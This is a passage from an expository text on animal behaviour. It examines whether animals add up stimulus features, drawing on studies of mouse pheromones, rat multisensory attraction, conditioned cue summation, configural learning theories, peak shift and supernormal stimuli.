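The simplest test, giving a male a very large dose of one cue to see whether he mounts more, could mislead because receptors have a maximum response. The researchers painted the oestrogens on at 10 micromolar, 100,000 times the lowest concentration that activated the receptors in tissue slices. How much reached the males' noses is unknown, but the receptors may already have been close to their limit. If the oestrus cue can never contribute more than 7 of the 10 points, no dose of it will be enough alone, and a male that adds the cues together will seem to require both.

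Lower doses would make a better test. The experimenter could find the smallest amount of oestrogen that works with a full dose of T16, then halve the T16 and search again. If the male now needs more oestrogen, more of one cue can make up for less of the other, which rules out a strict conjunction. He may still be multiplying the cues instead of adding them, since a product also allows this. Adding and multiplying differ when one cue is completely absent, because the product is then zero regardless of the amount of the other cue.

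A third cue could also test whether the pheromones' effects add up to a threshold. If they do, a cue that adds to the total should let the male respond to one pheromone without the other. Female calls are a candidate. Ronald and colleagues tested nine males twice with each of five stimuli: urine, ultrasonic calls, squeaks, urine with ultrasonic calls, and urine with squeaks. The males courted most when they had both urine and ultrasonic calls. An experimenter could therefore add these calls to T16 alone and to the oestrogens alone. If either combination increases mounting, the other pheromone is not strictly necessary.

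A nerve cell can detect a conjunction by adding its inputs, if it fires only above a threshold that neither input can reach alone. Haga-Yamanaka and colleagues suggested that such a combination might take place in the accessory olfactory bulb, where vomeronasal signals first arrive in the brain and single cells collect input from several places. Not every pheromone has to be combined with another, however. ESP1, a peptide that male mice secrete, causes females to adopt the mating posture through a single kind of receptor. The review *Cupid's quiver* describes a second apparent conjunction, in which male laboratory mice attack pups only when a particular smell and body shape occur together.

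### A second sense and a third

The same question applies to stimuli from different senses. In *A cooperative function for multisensory stimuli in the induction of approach behavior*, Ågmo and Snoeren (2017) tested how the smell, sight and calls of a receptive female rat affect a male's approach. They included a fourth category, "others", for anything else a live female provides, such as the sound of her footsteps or the movement of air.

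The researchers tested all 16 combinations, using a separate group of 9 to 12 males for each. A male spent ten minutes in an arena between two cages, one holding another male and the other holding the stimulus. To present smell alone, they used a cage in which a receptive female had spent six hours. To present sight alone, they showed an anaesthetised female to a male that they had made unable to smell. They removed sight by testing in the dark and calls by cutting the nerves to the female's larynx.

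Males preferred the other male to an empty cage or to recorded female calls. With smell, sight or "others" alone, they lost this preference and spent about equal time at each cage. They preferred the female to the male when smell was combined with sight or with "others". Combining sight with "others" did not produce this preference. Adding a third modality to an effective pair did not make the female more attractive.

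The pattern looks like a logical rule, smell AND (sight OR others), but a weighted sum can also produce it. For example, smell could have a weight of 3, "others" 2, sight 1 and calls −1, with the male preferring the female when the score reaches 4. Smell with sight then scores 4 and smell with "others" 5, but smell alone scores 3, as do sight and "others" together. Of the 16 combinations, exactly those that the males significantly preferred to the other male score at least 4. The weights also account for one odd result, in which calls appeared to cancel the attraction of smell and sight, though Ågmo and Snoeren suspected that this was an artefact. The rats' preferences are therefore consistent with a sum, whereas no weights and threshold could produce the pattern of owl and shrike features above.

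The lack of an effect from a third modality is also weak evidence against addition. The researchers measured preference as the time spent near the stimulus divided by the time spent near both cages. Suppose this share equals the attraction of the stimulus divided by the total attraction of both cages, and the other male has an attraction of 1. Stimuli with attractions of 1, 2 and 3 would then score 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75. The second unit of attraction raises the score by 0.17 and the third by only 0.08, even though the male adds them exactly. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gain of 0.08 would usually be too small to detect in an experiment of this size.

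Removing the males' sense of smell also made them approach both cages less and left them unable to smell the male in the other cage. Equal time with each could therefore mean that the female had become more attractive or that the test male had lost interest in both. No group without a sense of smell chose between a male and an empty cage, which would have provided the baseline.

Frank Beach took the opposite approach in 1942, removing senses from male rats and observing whether they still mated. Losing one sense did not necessarily affect copulation, but losing two or three reduced it. Beach concluded that no single sense was essential or sufficient, and inferred that their effects add up. A sum with a threshold would explain this well. If four senses each contribute 1 point and mating requires 3, a male can lose any one of them but not two. Beach also found that losing several senses impaired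 mating more in inexperienced males, so experience may lower the threshold or increase the weight of the remaining cues.

### Names for combined effects

In *Communication Goes Multimodal*, Partan and Marler (1999) proposed a classification for such results that starts with the response to each component alone. Components that produce the same response are redundant. Together, they may produce that same response (equivalence) or a stronger one (enhancement). *Issues in the Classification of Multimodal Communication Signals* (Partan and Marler, 2005) applied the classification to examples from many animals and senses.

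Components that produce different responses are nonredundant, and their combination can have four outcomes:

- **Independence:** the animal gives both responses.
- **Dominance:** it gives only the response to one component.
- **Modulation:** one component changes the strength of the response to the other.
- **Emergence:** the combination produces a new response.

Partan (2013), in *Ten unanswered questions in multimodal communication*, divided enhancement into three grades: minor enhancement, which is less than the sum of the separate responses; summation, which equals that sum; and multiplicative enhancement, which exceeds it. Seitz's rule covers only summation, the exact addition of redundant features.

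In *Describing and understanding behavioral responses to multiple stressors and multiple stimuli*, Hale, Piggott and Swearer (2016) later used the names differently, matching the classification to the statistical categories of additive, antagonistic and synergistic effects. They count exact addition of redundant stimuli as equivalence and reserve enhancement for effects greater than the sum. If two features each add 3 bites a minute and together add 6, Partan would call the result enhancement, but Hale and colleagues would call it equivalence.

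The table uses Partan and Marler's original definitions.

| Combination | Result | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Two owl features (flycatcher) | one enlarges the effect of the other | enhancement |
| Owl and shrike features (flycatcher) | little or no gain from mixing | equivalence |
| T16 and sulphated oestrogens (mouse) | increased mounting only together | enhancement or emergence |
| Urine and ultrasonic calls (mouse) | strongest courtship together | modulation |
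| Smell and sight (rat) | female more attractive than with either alone | enhancement |
| Smell and calls (rat) | calls add nothing | dominance of smell |
| A third modality added to an effective pair (rat) | no further gain | equivalence |

The mouse pheromones are hard to classify. Hale and colleagues define emergence as any non-additive result from two stimuli that have no effect separately, so the pheromones qualify. But males also mount females painted with saline, so mounting is not a new behaviour. If the pheromones' effects add up and must pass a threshold, this would be a case of enhancement. Dominance, by contrast, fits Seitz's rule whenever one feature has a weight of zero, as most of the colours on Leong's cichlids did.

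The classification describes an animal's response, not how the animal combines the features. Owl and shrike features count as redundant because both release mobbing, although Curio's evidence suggests that they act through separate channels. The scheme also requires measuring effect sizes. Hale and colleagues point out that when one stimulus strengthens a response and another weakens it, a significant interaction cannot show whether one dominates or modulates the other. They recommend calculating each effect with its confidence interval. *Evolution and function of multimodal courtship displays* (Mitoyen, Quigley and Fusani, 2019) cites a growing number of studies in which the response to several signals differs from the sum of the separate responses. Effect sizes with confidence intervals would also show how far those responses depart from addition.

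The same combination can belong in more than one category, depending on which response is measured. In *Aggressive Bimodal Communication in Domestic Dogs, Canis familiaris*, dogs responded for longer to an aggressive signal that they could both see and hear than to the sight or sound alone, which is enhancement. Whether they approached or retreated did not depend on the number of senses involved, which is equivalence. The proportion of motor responses fitted neither category.

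## Summation of learned cues in infants, rats and pigeons

Researchers considered nearly all the responses described so far unlearned, and Lorenz treated summation as a property of innate releasing mechanisms. To test whether learned cues also add up, an experimenter can train an animal to respond to two cues that previously meant nothing to it, then present them together.

### A figure and its parts in infants

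The psychologist T. G. R. Bower tested Seitz's rule in *Heterogeneous summation in human infants* (1966). If the rule holds for infants, their response to a whole figure should equal the sum of their responses to its parts. Bower conditioned infants between 8 and 20 weeks old to turn their heads when they saw a compound figure. He then showed them the figure and its parts separately and compared the numbers of responses. Up to about 16 weeks, the responses to the parts added up to roughly the number for the whole figure. At 20 weeks, the infants responded more to the whole figure than to all the parts combined.

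The younger infants seem to have followed Seitz's rule with a figure they had only just learned. But adding raw responses counts the baseline once for every part, just as adding the responses to two dummies counts the effect of the bare dummy twice. If effects add exactly, infants should therefore make fewer responses to the whole figure than the total for its separate parts, unless they never turn their heads spontaneously.

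An infant could also produce Bower's equality without adding anything. If it learned about only one part, it might respond 12 times to that part, never to the others, and 12 times to the whole. In a group of such infants, each of which learned about a different part, the averages would be 4, 4, 4 and 12, which looks like perfect summation. Checking that individual infants respond to more than one part would rule this out.

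Quinn, Burke and Rush (1993), in *Part-Whole Perception in Early Infancy*, found that infants see more than separate parts at three months, although the change at 20 weeks might suggest otherwise. They showed one group of 24 infants a square array of 16 small shapes in alternating dark and light columns, and another group the same shapes in alternating rows. They then let the infants choose between looking at vertical and horizontal stripes, since infants tend to look longer at what is new to them. Infants who had seen rows spent 61% of their looking time on the vertical stripes, compared with 43% for infants who had seen columns and 51% for a control group that had seen neither array. The difference between the two trained groups was clear, but the column group differed only marginally from the controls.

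Both arrays contained eight dark and eight light shapes, so infants could not have told them apart just by totalling the shapes. Further experiments suggested that the infants also kept track of the individual shapes within the rows and columns. Three-month-olds can therefore respond to an arrangement as well as to its parts, and Bower's younger infants may have done so too.

### Two signals for food in rats

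Conditioning experiments with animals allow much tighter control. Many researchers have reported that an animal responds more to two separately trained cues together than to either alone, but this shows only that the second cue adds something. In *Summation of reinforcement rates when conditioned stimuli are presented in compound*, Andrew and Harris (2011) measured how much it adds.

They trained 16 hungry rats with four cues: a tone, a white noise, a steady light and a flashing light. Each cue ended with the delivery of a food pellet, and the rats came to poke their heads into the food tray while they waited. The researchers varied the duration of every cue at random, so that a rat could not time the pellet and poked at a steady rate throughout. Cue A lasted 50 seconds on average and cue B 75 seconds. The other two cues always came together, as a pair that lasted 30 seconds on average. One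 pellet per 50 seconds plus one per 75 seconds makes one per 30 seconds:

1/50 + 1/75 = 1/30.

If rats learn how often food comes during each cue, and add these rates when two cues occur together, they should respond to A and B together as often as they respond to the trained 30-second pair. After 35 days of training, the researchers began adding a few trials of A with B. The rats made 0.53 responses a second to A and B together and 0.54 to the trained pair.

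The second and third experiments, each with 16 new rats, addressed possible flaws. In the second, the rats never encountered a pair of cues in training, so they could not transfer a response from one pair to another. In the third, all cues lasted 10 seconds on average and differed in how often food followed.

| Experiment | Cues presented together | Single cue or pair with the summed food rate | Responses per second to the combination | Responses per second to the match |
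|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s and 75 s | 30 s (a pair) | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 50 s and 75 s | 30 s | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 75 s and 150 s | 50 s | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 3 | food on 17% and 17% of trials | food on 33% of trials | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Some of the matches are more precise than others. Based on the spread Andrew and Harris give for the differences between individual rats, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05 responses per second in the first experiment. For the first pair in the second experiment it is about 0.08, which is large compared with a rate of 0.28.

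The responses themselves do not add. Earlier work from the same laboratory had shown that the response rate R rises with the food rate r along a curve that flattens out,

R = Ar/(r + c),

where A is the highest rate the rat can reach and c is the food rate that brings it halfway there. Suppose that A is 1 response a second and c is one pellet per 30 seconds. Cue A then draws 0.375 responses a second, cue B draws 0.286, and a cue with the summed food rate draws 0.5. An experimenter who added the response rates would expect 0.66 and report a shortfall, though the rat had added the food rates perfectly. Andrew and Harris avoided the problem much as Baerends did with his gulls, by finding a third stimulus to which the animal responds equally. Their comparison holds for any response scale that rises with what the rat has learned.

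The result also bears on what the rats were adding. In the influential theory that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, a cue gains strength V each time food follows it, by

ΔV = k(λ − ΣV),

where λ is the most that the food can support, k is the speed of learning and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. Unrewarded time lowers V again. If food arrives at rate r and strength otherwise drains away at a rate of e times V, gains and losses balance for a single cue when rk(λ − V) = eV, or

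V = λr/(r + e/k).

This is the same flattening curve as before, so the strengths of two weakly rewarded cues sum to more than the strength of one cue with the combined food rate (0.66 against 0.5 in the example). The rats should therefore have responded more to A and B together than to the match, but they did not. Even under the version of the theory most favourable to Rescorla and Wagner, the data favoured equal responding by 9 to 1 in the first experiment, but by only 1.4 to 1 and 2.5 to 1 in the second. Rats that add food rates directly, as Gallistel and Gibbon proposed in 2000, would respond equally in every comparison.

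### Two lights on one screen

Pigeons, by contrast, did not always show summation. In *Some determinants of response summation*, Aydın and Pearce (1997) ran four experiments with visual stimuli on a television screen. In the first, pigeons that had earned food by responding to each of two stimuli separately responded no more to the two together than to one. The stimuli did sum under other conditions in the series.

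Part of the reason may be how a pigeon sees two small stimuli side by side. In *Summation in autoshaping*, Rescorla and Coldwell (1995) used the pigeon's habit of pecking at a small light that signals grain. They trained birds to peck at two coloured shapes, A and C, and to ignore two others, B and D, that never led to food. The birds pecked at A and C side by side no more than at C alone, and less than at A alone. In case the birds were already pecking as fast as they could, Rescorla and Coldwell tried shapes that drew only moderate pecking, but these did not sum either. Two shapes might also have drawn the bird's pecks to different places, but laying one shape over the other made no difference.

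They then looked for summation in another measure. A pigeon will also peck at a new light that is followed by a trained signal instead of by food, and the signal's strength affects how much it pecks. If two trained shapes together are stronger than one, a light followed by both should draw more pecks than a light followed by one. It did not, and by the third day it drew fewer. When the trained signals were a noise and a flicker of the house lights, however, the light followed by both drew more pecks than the lights followed by only one. The same happened with a noise and a small black-and-white pinwheel.

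The noise and the pinwheel also show how easily an experimenter can miss summation. Pigeons pecked at the pinwheel about equally with the noise and without it, 151 and 158 times a minute. The summation showed only in their pecks at the light that signalled the pair.

Rescorla and Coldwell concluded that two small visual stimuli interact perceptually, so that the bird does not fully recognise either one in the pair. Consistent with this, responses to the lights summed when the bird saw them one after the other. Andrew and Harris always combined a sound with a light, which may be why their rats summed the cues so well. The parts of Bower's figures, like the markings on a fish, are all visual and close together, so one would expect them to interfere the most.

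Summation also depends on what the cues replace on the screen. When a pigeon learns about A alone, something else fills the place where B will later appear. Pearce, Redhead and George (2002), in *Summation in autoshaping is affected by the similarity of the visual stimuli*, found that pigeons responded more strongly to A and B together if the stimulation that each had displaced resembled A and B than if it differed from them. This fits the idea that the bird responds to the whole scene, and responds less the more the scene has changed since training.

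### Values for elements or values for wholes

In an elemental theory, such as Rescorla and Wagner's, each cue carries its own value, and the animal adds the values of the cues present. In a configural theory, the animal attaches a value to the whole combination. John Pearce proposed the best-known version in 1987. An animal that has learned about A and B separately has no value for the pair AB, so it borrows one from each in proportion to similarity. In Rescorla and Coldwell's summary, the similarity of A to AB is the share of the pair's total intensity that A contributes, so

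V(AB) = V(A) × I(A)/(I(A) + I(B)) + V(B) × I(B)/(I(A) + I(B)),

where I is the intensity of a cue. This is a weighted average. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and they are equally intense, the pair is worth 7, whereas an elemental theory gives 14. If both are worth 10, the pair is worth 10, and there is no summation.

The pigeons' failure to sum two shapes seems to support averaging, but other combinations in the same experiment do not. C was as effective beside the unrewarded shape B as it was alone, and A was as effective beside the unrewarded D as it was alone. Averaging would halve the value in both cases. Unless pecking barely slows when value halves, the birds acted as if only the stronger shape affected their response. Rescorla and Coldwell later designed an experiment in which Pearce's theory predicted summation, but the results did not confirm the prediction.

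Patterning, in which an animal must respond differently to a pair of cues than to either cue alone, is harder for elemental theories to explain. In positive patterning, food follows the two cues together but neither alone. If the response were proportional to the sum of the cues' values, an animal that did not respond to either cue would not respond to the pair. A threshold solves this, because two values that are each too low to produce a response can exceed the threshold when added. A threshold may also explain the effect of the two odours that promote mounting in male mice.

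No threshold can rescue the sum in negative patterning, where food follows each cue alone but not the two together. Let the animal respond when its score reaches T. With no cue present the score is w₀, which is below T, and the cues add a and b. To respond to each cue alone, the animal needs

w₀ + a ≥ T and w₀ + b ≥ T.

Adding these and subtracting w₀ gives

w₀ + a + b ≥ 2T − w₀,

which is greater than T because w₀ is less than T. The animal must therefore respond to the pair as well. Yet dogs, rats, rabbits and pigeons can all learn to withhold the response. The structure is the same as in the toad's response to bars, with "present" and "absent" in place of horizontal and vertical.

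Each theory can solve the problem. An elemental theorist can assume an extra cue that is present only when A and B occur together. If A and B are worth 10 each and the extra cue −20, the pair scores 0. This extra cue is the product term that let the weighted sum fit any four scores. In Pearce's theory, the pair acquires its own value, and half of each value carries over between the pair and a single cue. With values of 20 for A, 20 for B and −20 for the pair, a single cue scores 20 − 10 = 10 and the pair scores −20 + 10 + 10 = 0.

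Elemental and configural theories can both explain patterning, so the summation of separately trained cues is a better way to distinguish them. Later elemental models make even this test less decisive. One, by Wagner and Brandon, has an adjustable parameter that allows anything from full summation to no response to the pair. Andrew and Harris object that such models can't be refuted because they make no definite prediction, and that a theory that predicted the exact result deserves more credit. This criticism is fair, but the pigeons' results are equally a problem for any theory with a single fixed rule.

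### What summation says about innateness

The rats added signals that had no natural connection with food and that the experimenters assigned differently from rat to rat. Evolution cannot have set the value of a tone that signalled a pellet every 50 seconds to one rat and every 75 seconds to another. Summation alone therefore does not show that a response is innate, since it is equally compatible with learned weights. Experience can alter the weights even in a response that ethologists studied as instinctive, as the gulls that came to prefer the odd dummies they had incubated show. Nor does a lack of summation show that a response is learned, because the flycatchers that Curio raised by hand mobbed predators they had never met, although owl features and shrike features do not add.

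Lorenz could still be right that innate releasing mechanisms add up their sign stimuli, but the evidence that a mechanism is innate has to come from something other than summation, chiefly from animals raised without the relevant experience. Seitz's isolated male responded to the same features as other males, but this does not show that he gave them the same weights. A direct test would repeat Leong's measurements on males that had never seen another adult, to find out whether the effects of the eye-bar and the orange patch still add. This would be difficult because isolation makes a male so much less ready to attack that he may hardly bite at all, which would leave little for the patch to reduce. Restoring his readiness with dummies of a territorial male would give him the experience that the isolation was meant to prevent.

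## Why a weighted sum favours extreme values

When an animal adds up weighted features, the object with the highest score is usually not the natural one, whether the animal inherits its weights or learns them. The herring gulls that preferred an oversized green egg to their own are an example. The effect follows from the summation formula and doesn't depend on anything peculiar to gulls.

### A constant slope has no peak

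In the formula V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, each additional unit of the first feature changes the score by w₁, however much of that feature the object already has. The score therefore cannot peak at an intermediate value. Over any range of the feature, it is highest at the top end if the weight is positive and at the bottom end if the weight is negative. Because the contributions add, the best end for one feature does not depend on the others, so the highest-scoring dummy has every feature at one end of its range. For Leong's cichlids, that was the dummy with an eye-bar and no orange patch.

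A rule that scores closeness to a stored template behaves differently. One such rule is

V = −k(x − t)²,

where t is the template's value and k sets how fast the score drops away from it. The slope is −2k(x − t), which is positive below t, zero at t and negative above it. The table compares the two rules for eggs of different lengths, with 1.0 as the normal length, a weight of 10 in the sum, and k = 10 and t = 1.0 in the template.

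| Egg length | Score from a sum | Score from a template |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 15 | −2.5 |
| 2.0 | 20 | −10 |

Both rules rank a normal egg above a half-sized one. They differ only for eggs longer than normal, so an experimenter who tests only natural and undersized eggs cannot tell which rule the bird follows.

Adding contributions makes extreme values best when each feature's contribution keeps rising or keeps falling as the feature increases, as in the formula with fixed weights. Receptor cells give one reason to expect this, since many of them respond more to stronger stimulation. But the rule also allows a feature's contribution to rise and then fall, and then a middling value can be best. The invented scores for the toad added exactly, yet the best square was of middling size.

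### Overlap between patterns of receptor activity

Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), described each stimulus by its effect on the animal's sense organ. Every receptor cell responds with an activity between 0 and 1, so an organ with two receptors turns any stimulus into a pair of numbers. To relate two stimuli, a and b, they multiplied the two activities of each receptor and added the products:

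a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

They called this quantity the overlap. A stimulus can overlap more with a more intense stimulus than with itself, so overlap cannot be a measure of similarity, since nothing is more similar to a stimulus than the stimulus itself. For example, the stimulus (0.6, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 with itself, but an overlap of 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60 with the more intense stimulus (0.9, 0.3).

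Distance misses this difference. The weaker version (0.3, 0.1) lies exactly as far from a as the stronger one does, about 0.32, but its overlap with a is only 0.20. Ghirlanda and Enquist connected the two measures by an identity,

a·b = ½(|a|² + |b|² − d²),

in which |a| and |b| are the intensities of the stimuli and d is the distance between them. Overlap thus rewards closeness and intensity together. With a and its stronger version, the formula gives ½(0.40 + 0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60, as before.

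Most animals have also met things that they should ignore. For an animal that has learned or evolved to respond to a positive stimulus p and not to a negative stimulus n, Ghirlanda and Enquist ranked any new stimulus s by the difference between two overlaps:

score = s·p − s·n = (p₁ − n₁)s₁ + (p₂ − n₂)s₂ + …

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of receptor activities. Each receptor's weight is its activity for the positive stimulus minus its activity for the negative one. If p is (0.6, 0.2) and n is (0.2, 0.6), the weights are 0.4 and −0.4.

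| Stimulus | Activity of the two receptors | Distance from the positive stimulus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.57 | −0.16 |
| Midway between the two | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0 |
| Positive | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Beyond the positive | (0.8, 0) | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Most extreme | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The stimulus (1, 0) scores two and a half times as much as the positive stimulus, even though the animal has never met it. The stimuli (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0) are equally far from the positive stimulus and have the same total activity. An animal that compared stimuli with a template of the positive stimulus by distance would therefore treat them alike, whereas one that used overlaps would ignore (0.4, 0.4) and prefer (0.8, 0) to the positive stimulus.

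The contrast between templates and sums is less sharp if the animal stores two templates, one for each stimulus, and goes by how much nearer an object is to the first than to the second. Measured in squared distances, this difference is

|s − n|² − |s − p|² = 2(s·p − s·n) + a constant,

which ranks all stimuli exactly as the overlap rule does. For (1, 0), the two squared distances are 1.00 and 0.20, and their difference of 0.80 is twice the score in the table. What produces the preference for extremes is the comparison with something to be avoided, and an animal could make that comparison with stored pictures as well as with a list of weights.

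The model predicts only the order of the responses. The score rises steadily along the straight line from n through p and continues to rise past p until some receptor reaches 0 or 1. Intensity experiments test this directly, because making a sound louder moves many receptors in the same direction at once. Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) trained two groups of rats with noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding one group for responding to the louder noise and the other for responding to the quieter one. In both groups, responses rose from the unrewarded intensity towards the rewarded one. Ghirlanda and Enquist reported that responses in such experiments commonly keep rising beyond the rewarded intensity, though some gradients are less regular. A template for 87 decibels would have produced a peak at that intensity. According to *Intensity generalisation*, a paper on these effects, such data are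 hard to reconcile with any theory in which animals' responses depend on distance.

Loudness is an easy case because everything changes together. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed a harder test with two white lights. In the rewarded display, one light is bright and the other dim, and in the unrewarded display this is reversed. The two displays have the same total intensity, like the positive and negative stimuli in the table. If the animal uses overlaps, it should still respond more strongly when the bright light is made brighter and the dim one dimmer.

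### Peak shift

Many stimuli vary without becoming stronger or weaker. When the wavelength of a light changes, some receptors in the eye become more active and others less, while the total stays roughly the same. By the identity above, if every test stimulus has the same intensity, its overlap with the trained stimulus depends only on the distance between them and is greatest at the trained stimulus. So a weighted sum of receptor activities can produce a peak along a range of wavelengths. No single wavelength produces the most extreme pattern, in which one receptor is at its maximum and the rest are silent.

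Jenkins and Harrison (1960) rewarded pigeons for responding during a tone of 1,000 hertz and not during silence. The birds then responded most to tones at or near 1,000 hertz, as the overlap model predicts, since silence overlaps equally with every tone.

The result changes when the negative stimulus lies close to the positive one on the same range. Hanson (1959) rewarded pigeons for pecking at a green light of 550 nanometres but not at one of 570. In a later test the birds pecked most at about 540, which they had never seen in training and which lay on the side away from the unrewarded light. Psychologists call this displacement peak shift. The peak moved further from 550 when the unrewarded wavelength was closer to it.

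In a textbook chapter on discrimination, the psychologist John Staddon derived the shift by subtracting a bell-shaped curve centred on the unrewarded wavelength from one centred on the rewarded wavelength. If both curves have the same height and a standard deviation of 20 nanometres, the difference peaks as follows.

| Unrewarded wavelength | Peak of the difference |
|---|---|
| 590 nm | 546 nm |
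| 570 nm | 539 nm |
| 560 nm | 535 nm |

Subtraction shifts the peak because the negative curve is steep at 550 nanometres, while the positive curve is flat at its top. A small step away from the unrewarded light therefore reduces the positive value only slightly and the negative value by more. Farther out, both curves approach zero, so the exaggeration stays mild.

Staddon attributed the subtraction to competition for time. During the unrewarded light, a pigeon takes up other activities, such as pacing and turning. Similar lights later prompt those activities too, leaving less time for pecking. The overlap model does not require competing activities, and it also accounts for the rats' behaviour. A difference of two bell-shaped curves cannot account for that behaviour because it always falls again eventually.

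Lorenz and Tinbergen's supernormal stimuli and the psychologists' peak shifts came from separate research traditions, but *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed both and found no difference in principle between them. Mate choice in zebra finches falls between the two. Young finches learn what a mate looks like from their parents, and Vos (1995) found that males preferred a beak colour shifted from their mother's in the direction away from their father's. The father's beak colour corresponds to Hanson's unrewarded light.

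The weak point in applying the model to wild animals is the choice of the negative stimulus, which the experimenter sets in a laboratory. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggested that gulls prefer some egg colours to the natural one because they discriminate eggs from the background of the nest. That is reasonable, but a theorist who picks the negative stimulus after seeing the preference can always place it on the opposite side of the natural colour from the preferred one. Raising birds on nests of different colours would show whether their preferred egg colour depends on the background.

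### Adding as a way of weighing evidence

Natural selection could favour an animal that adds features, because adding is the best way to combine independent pieces of evidence about what an object is. This could explain why animals prefer extremes, even though the preference looks like a defect.

Suppose that 90% of rivals and 10% of other fish carry a stripe. A stripe is nine times as common among rivals, so seeing one multiplies the odds that a fish is a rival by 9. This factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose also that 80% of rivals and 40% of other fish have a blue flank, which gives a ratio of 2. If the two features are independent within each kind of fish, so that striped rivals are no more often blue than plain ones are, a blue fish with a stripe has a ratio of 9 × 2 = 18. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

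ln 9 + ln 2 = 2.20 + 0.69 = 2.89 = ln 18.

A missing feature is also evidence. A fish without a stripe has a ratio of 10% to 90%, whose logarithm is −2.20, so having a stripe raises the total by 4.39 compared with not having one. An animal that adds these weights and responds when the total exceeds a threshold uses the evidence as well as possible. The best threshold depends on how common rivals are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

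The result depends on the features being independent. If the blue flank and the stripe always came together, the animal would learn no more from seeing both than from seeing one, and adding both weights would make it overconfident.

The same calculation applies to a feature that varies by degree, such as size or darkness. Let its values among targets, the objects worth responding to, follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Among the alternatives, the objects that the animal might mistake for targets, let the mean be 0 and the standard deviation again 1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

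x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2 = 2x − 2.

The squares cancel and leave a straight line, the feature multiplied by a weight of 2, plus a constant. Objects at x = 4 are far less common among targets than objects at x = 2, but they are even rarer among the alternatives. They are therefore about 400 times as common among targets as among alternatives, compared with about 7 times for objects at x = 2, the typical target value.

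The squares cancel only because the two standard deviations are equal. If the alternatives vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 2, the expression becomes

ln 2 + x²/8 − (x − 2)²/2.

Its slope is x/4 − (x − 2), which is zero at x = 8/3, or about 2.67.

| Value of the feature | Alternatives with standard deviation 1 | Alternatives with standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −1.31 |
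| 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2 (average target) | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 2.67 | 3.33 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 10.00 | −2.81 |

In the right-hand column, a slight exaggeration is the strongest evidence for a target, but above about 4.6 the object is more likely to be one of the alternatives, because only they vary enough to produce such values. Contributions from several such features still add exactly, but the shape of each depends on what else the animal is likely to meet.

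Bumblebees show the mild kind of preference. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, treated peak shift as a response to uncertainty about what a flower is. They let bees forage among artificial flowers, some of which offered no reward but resembled those that did. When they changed the abundance of the flowers, the spread of their colours or the reward, the bees came to prefer new colours that carried less risk of a mistake. Lynn and colleagues described such a preference as "directional, but limited". A later bumblebee experiment, in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, found a weak shift, with bees visiting a new colour on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded colour itself.

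The overlap model requires the animal to know only the average positive and negative stimulus, while Lynn and colleagues' likelihood account also requires it to know the spread of each kind. The likelihood account predicts that a wider spread of unrewarding flowers will turn an open-ended preference into a limited one. An experimenter could test this by keeping the average colours constant and varying only the spread.

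### Stimuli that selection never tested

The line 2x − 2 helps an animal only at values of x where targets and alternatives occur. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that selection does not correct responses to stimuli an animal never meets. A textbook from Macmillan applies the same reasoning to geese, which retrieve a football more readily than an egg. Geese that retrieved large eggs presumably left more young, and no goose ever lost young by preferring football-sized eggs, because no such eggs exist.

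In the example, there would be almost no selection between an animal whose score is 2x − 2 throughout and one whose score stops rising at x = 5. The two rank objects differently only above 5, a range that contains about one target in 740 and almost none of the alternatives. Even there, both animals respond to nearly everything, so the difference matters only in a choice between two objects that are both above 5.

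Staddon's argument explains why nothing lowers the response to extreme values, but not why it rises. An untested response could equally well be weak. The rise must come from how the animal extends its rule beyond the values it knows, and a weighted sum extends that rule in a straight line.

The argument also implies that a response should fall at large values if those values occur in nature and responding to them does harm. Toads fit this prediction. They hunt small squares and avoid large ones, and some of the large moving objects they encounter in nature are predators. Geese have no comparable reason to be wary of large eggs.

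### Dark butterflies and contrasting eggs

Male grayling butterflies fly up in pursuit of passing females. In work published in 1942, Tinbergen and his colleagues presented males with dummy females in different shades of grey, and the darker the dummy was, the more pursuits it provoked. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite the result as a case of an unlearned response that keeps rising. If males had a template of the female's own shade, they should have pursued the matching dummy most. Here reflected light has a negative weight, so the best value lies at the dark end of the scale. No dummy can reflect less than no light, so the result cannot show what males would do if the scale continued past black.

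When offered two plain grey eggs, herring gulls consistently chose the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer white eggs to darker ones. If lightness had a fixed positive weight in the sum, white should have ranked first. Either the contribution of lightness levels off, or white has some other disadvantage, such as being unfamiliar.

Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles on sand or gravel. Koehler and Zagarus (1937) found that the birds preferred dummies with black speckles on a white ground. Ghirlanda and Enquist explained the preference by taking the natural egg as the positive stimulus and the uniform, brownish-grey ground around the nest as the negative one. Suppose that one receptor looks at the egg's ground colour and another at a speckle. The natural egg gives (0.6, 0.3) and the nest gives (0.45, 0.45), so the weights are 0.15 and −0.15. The scores are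 then as follows:

| Egg | Activity of the two receptors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Black speckles on white | (1, 0) | 0.150 |
| Natural egg | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.045 |
| Plain egg in the colour of the nest | (0.45, 0.45) | 0 |
| Light speckles on a dark ground | (0.3, 0.6) | −0.045 |

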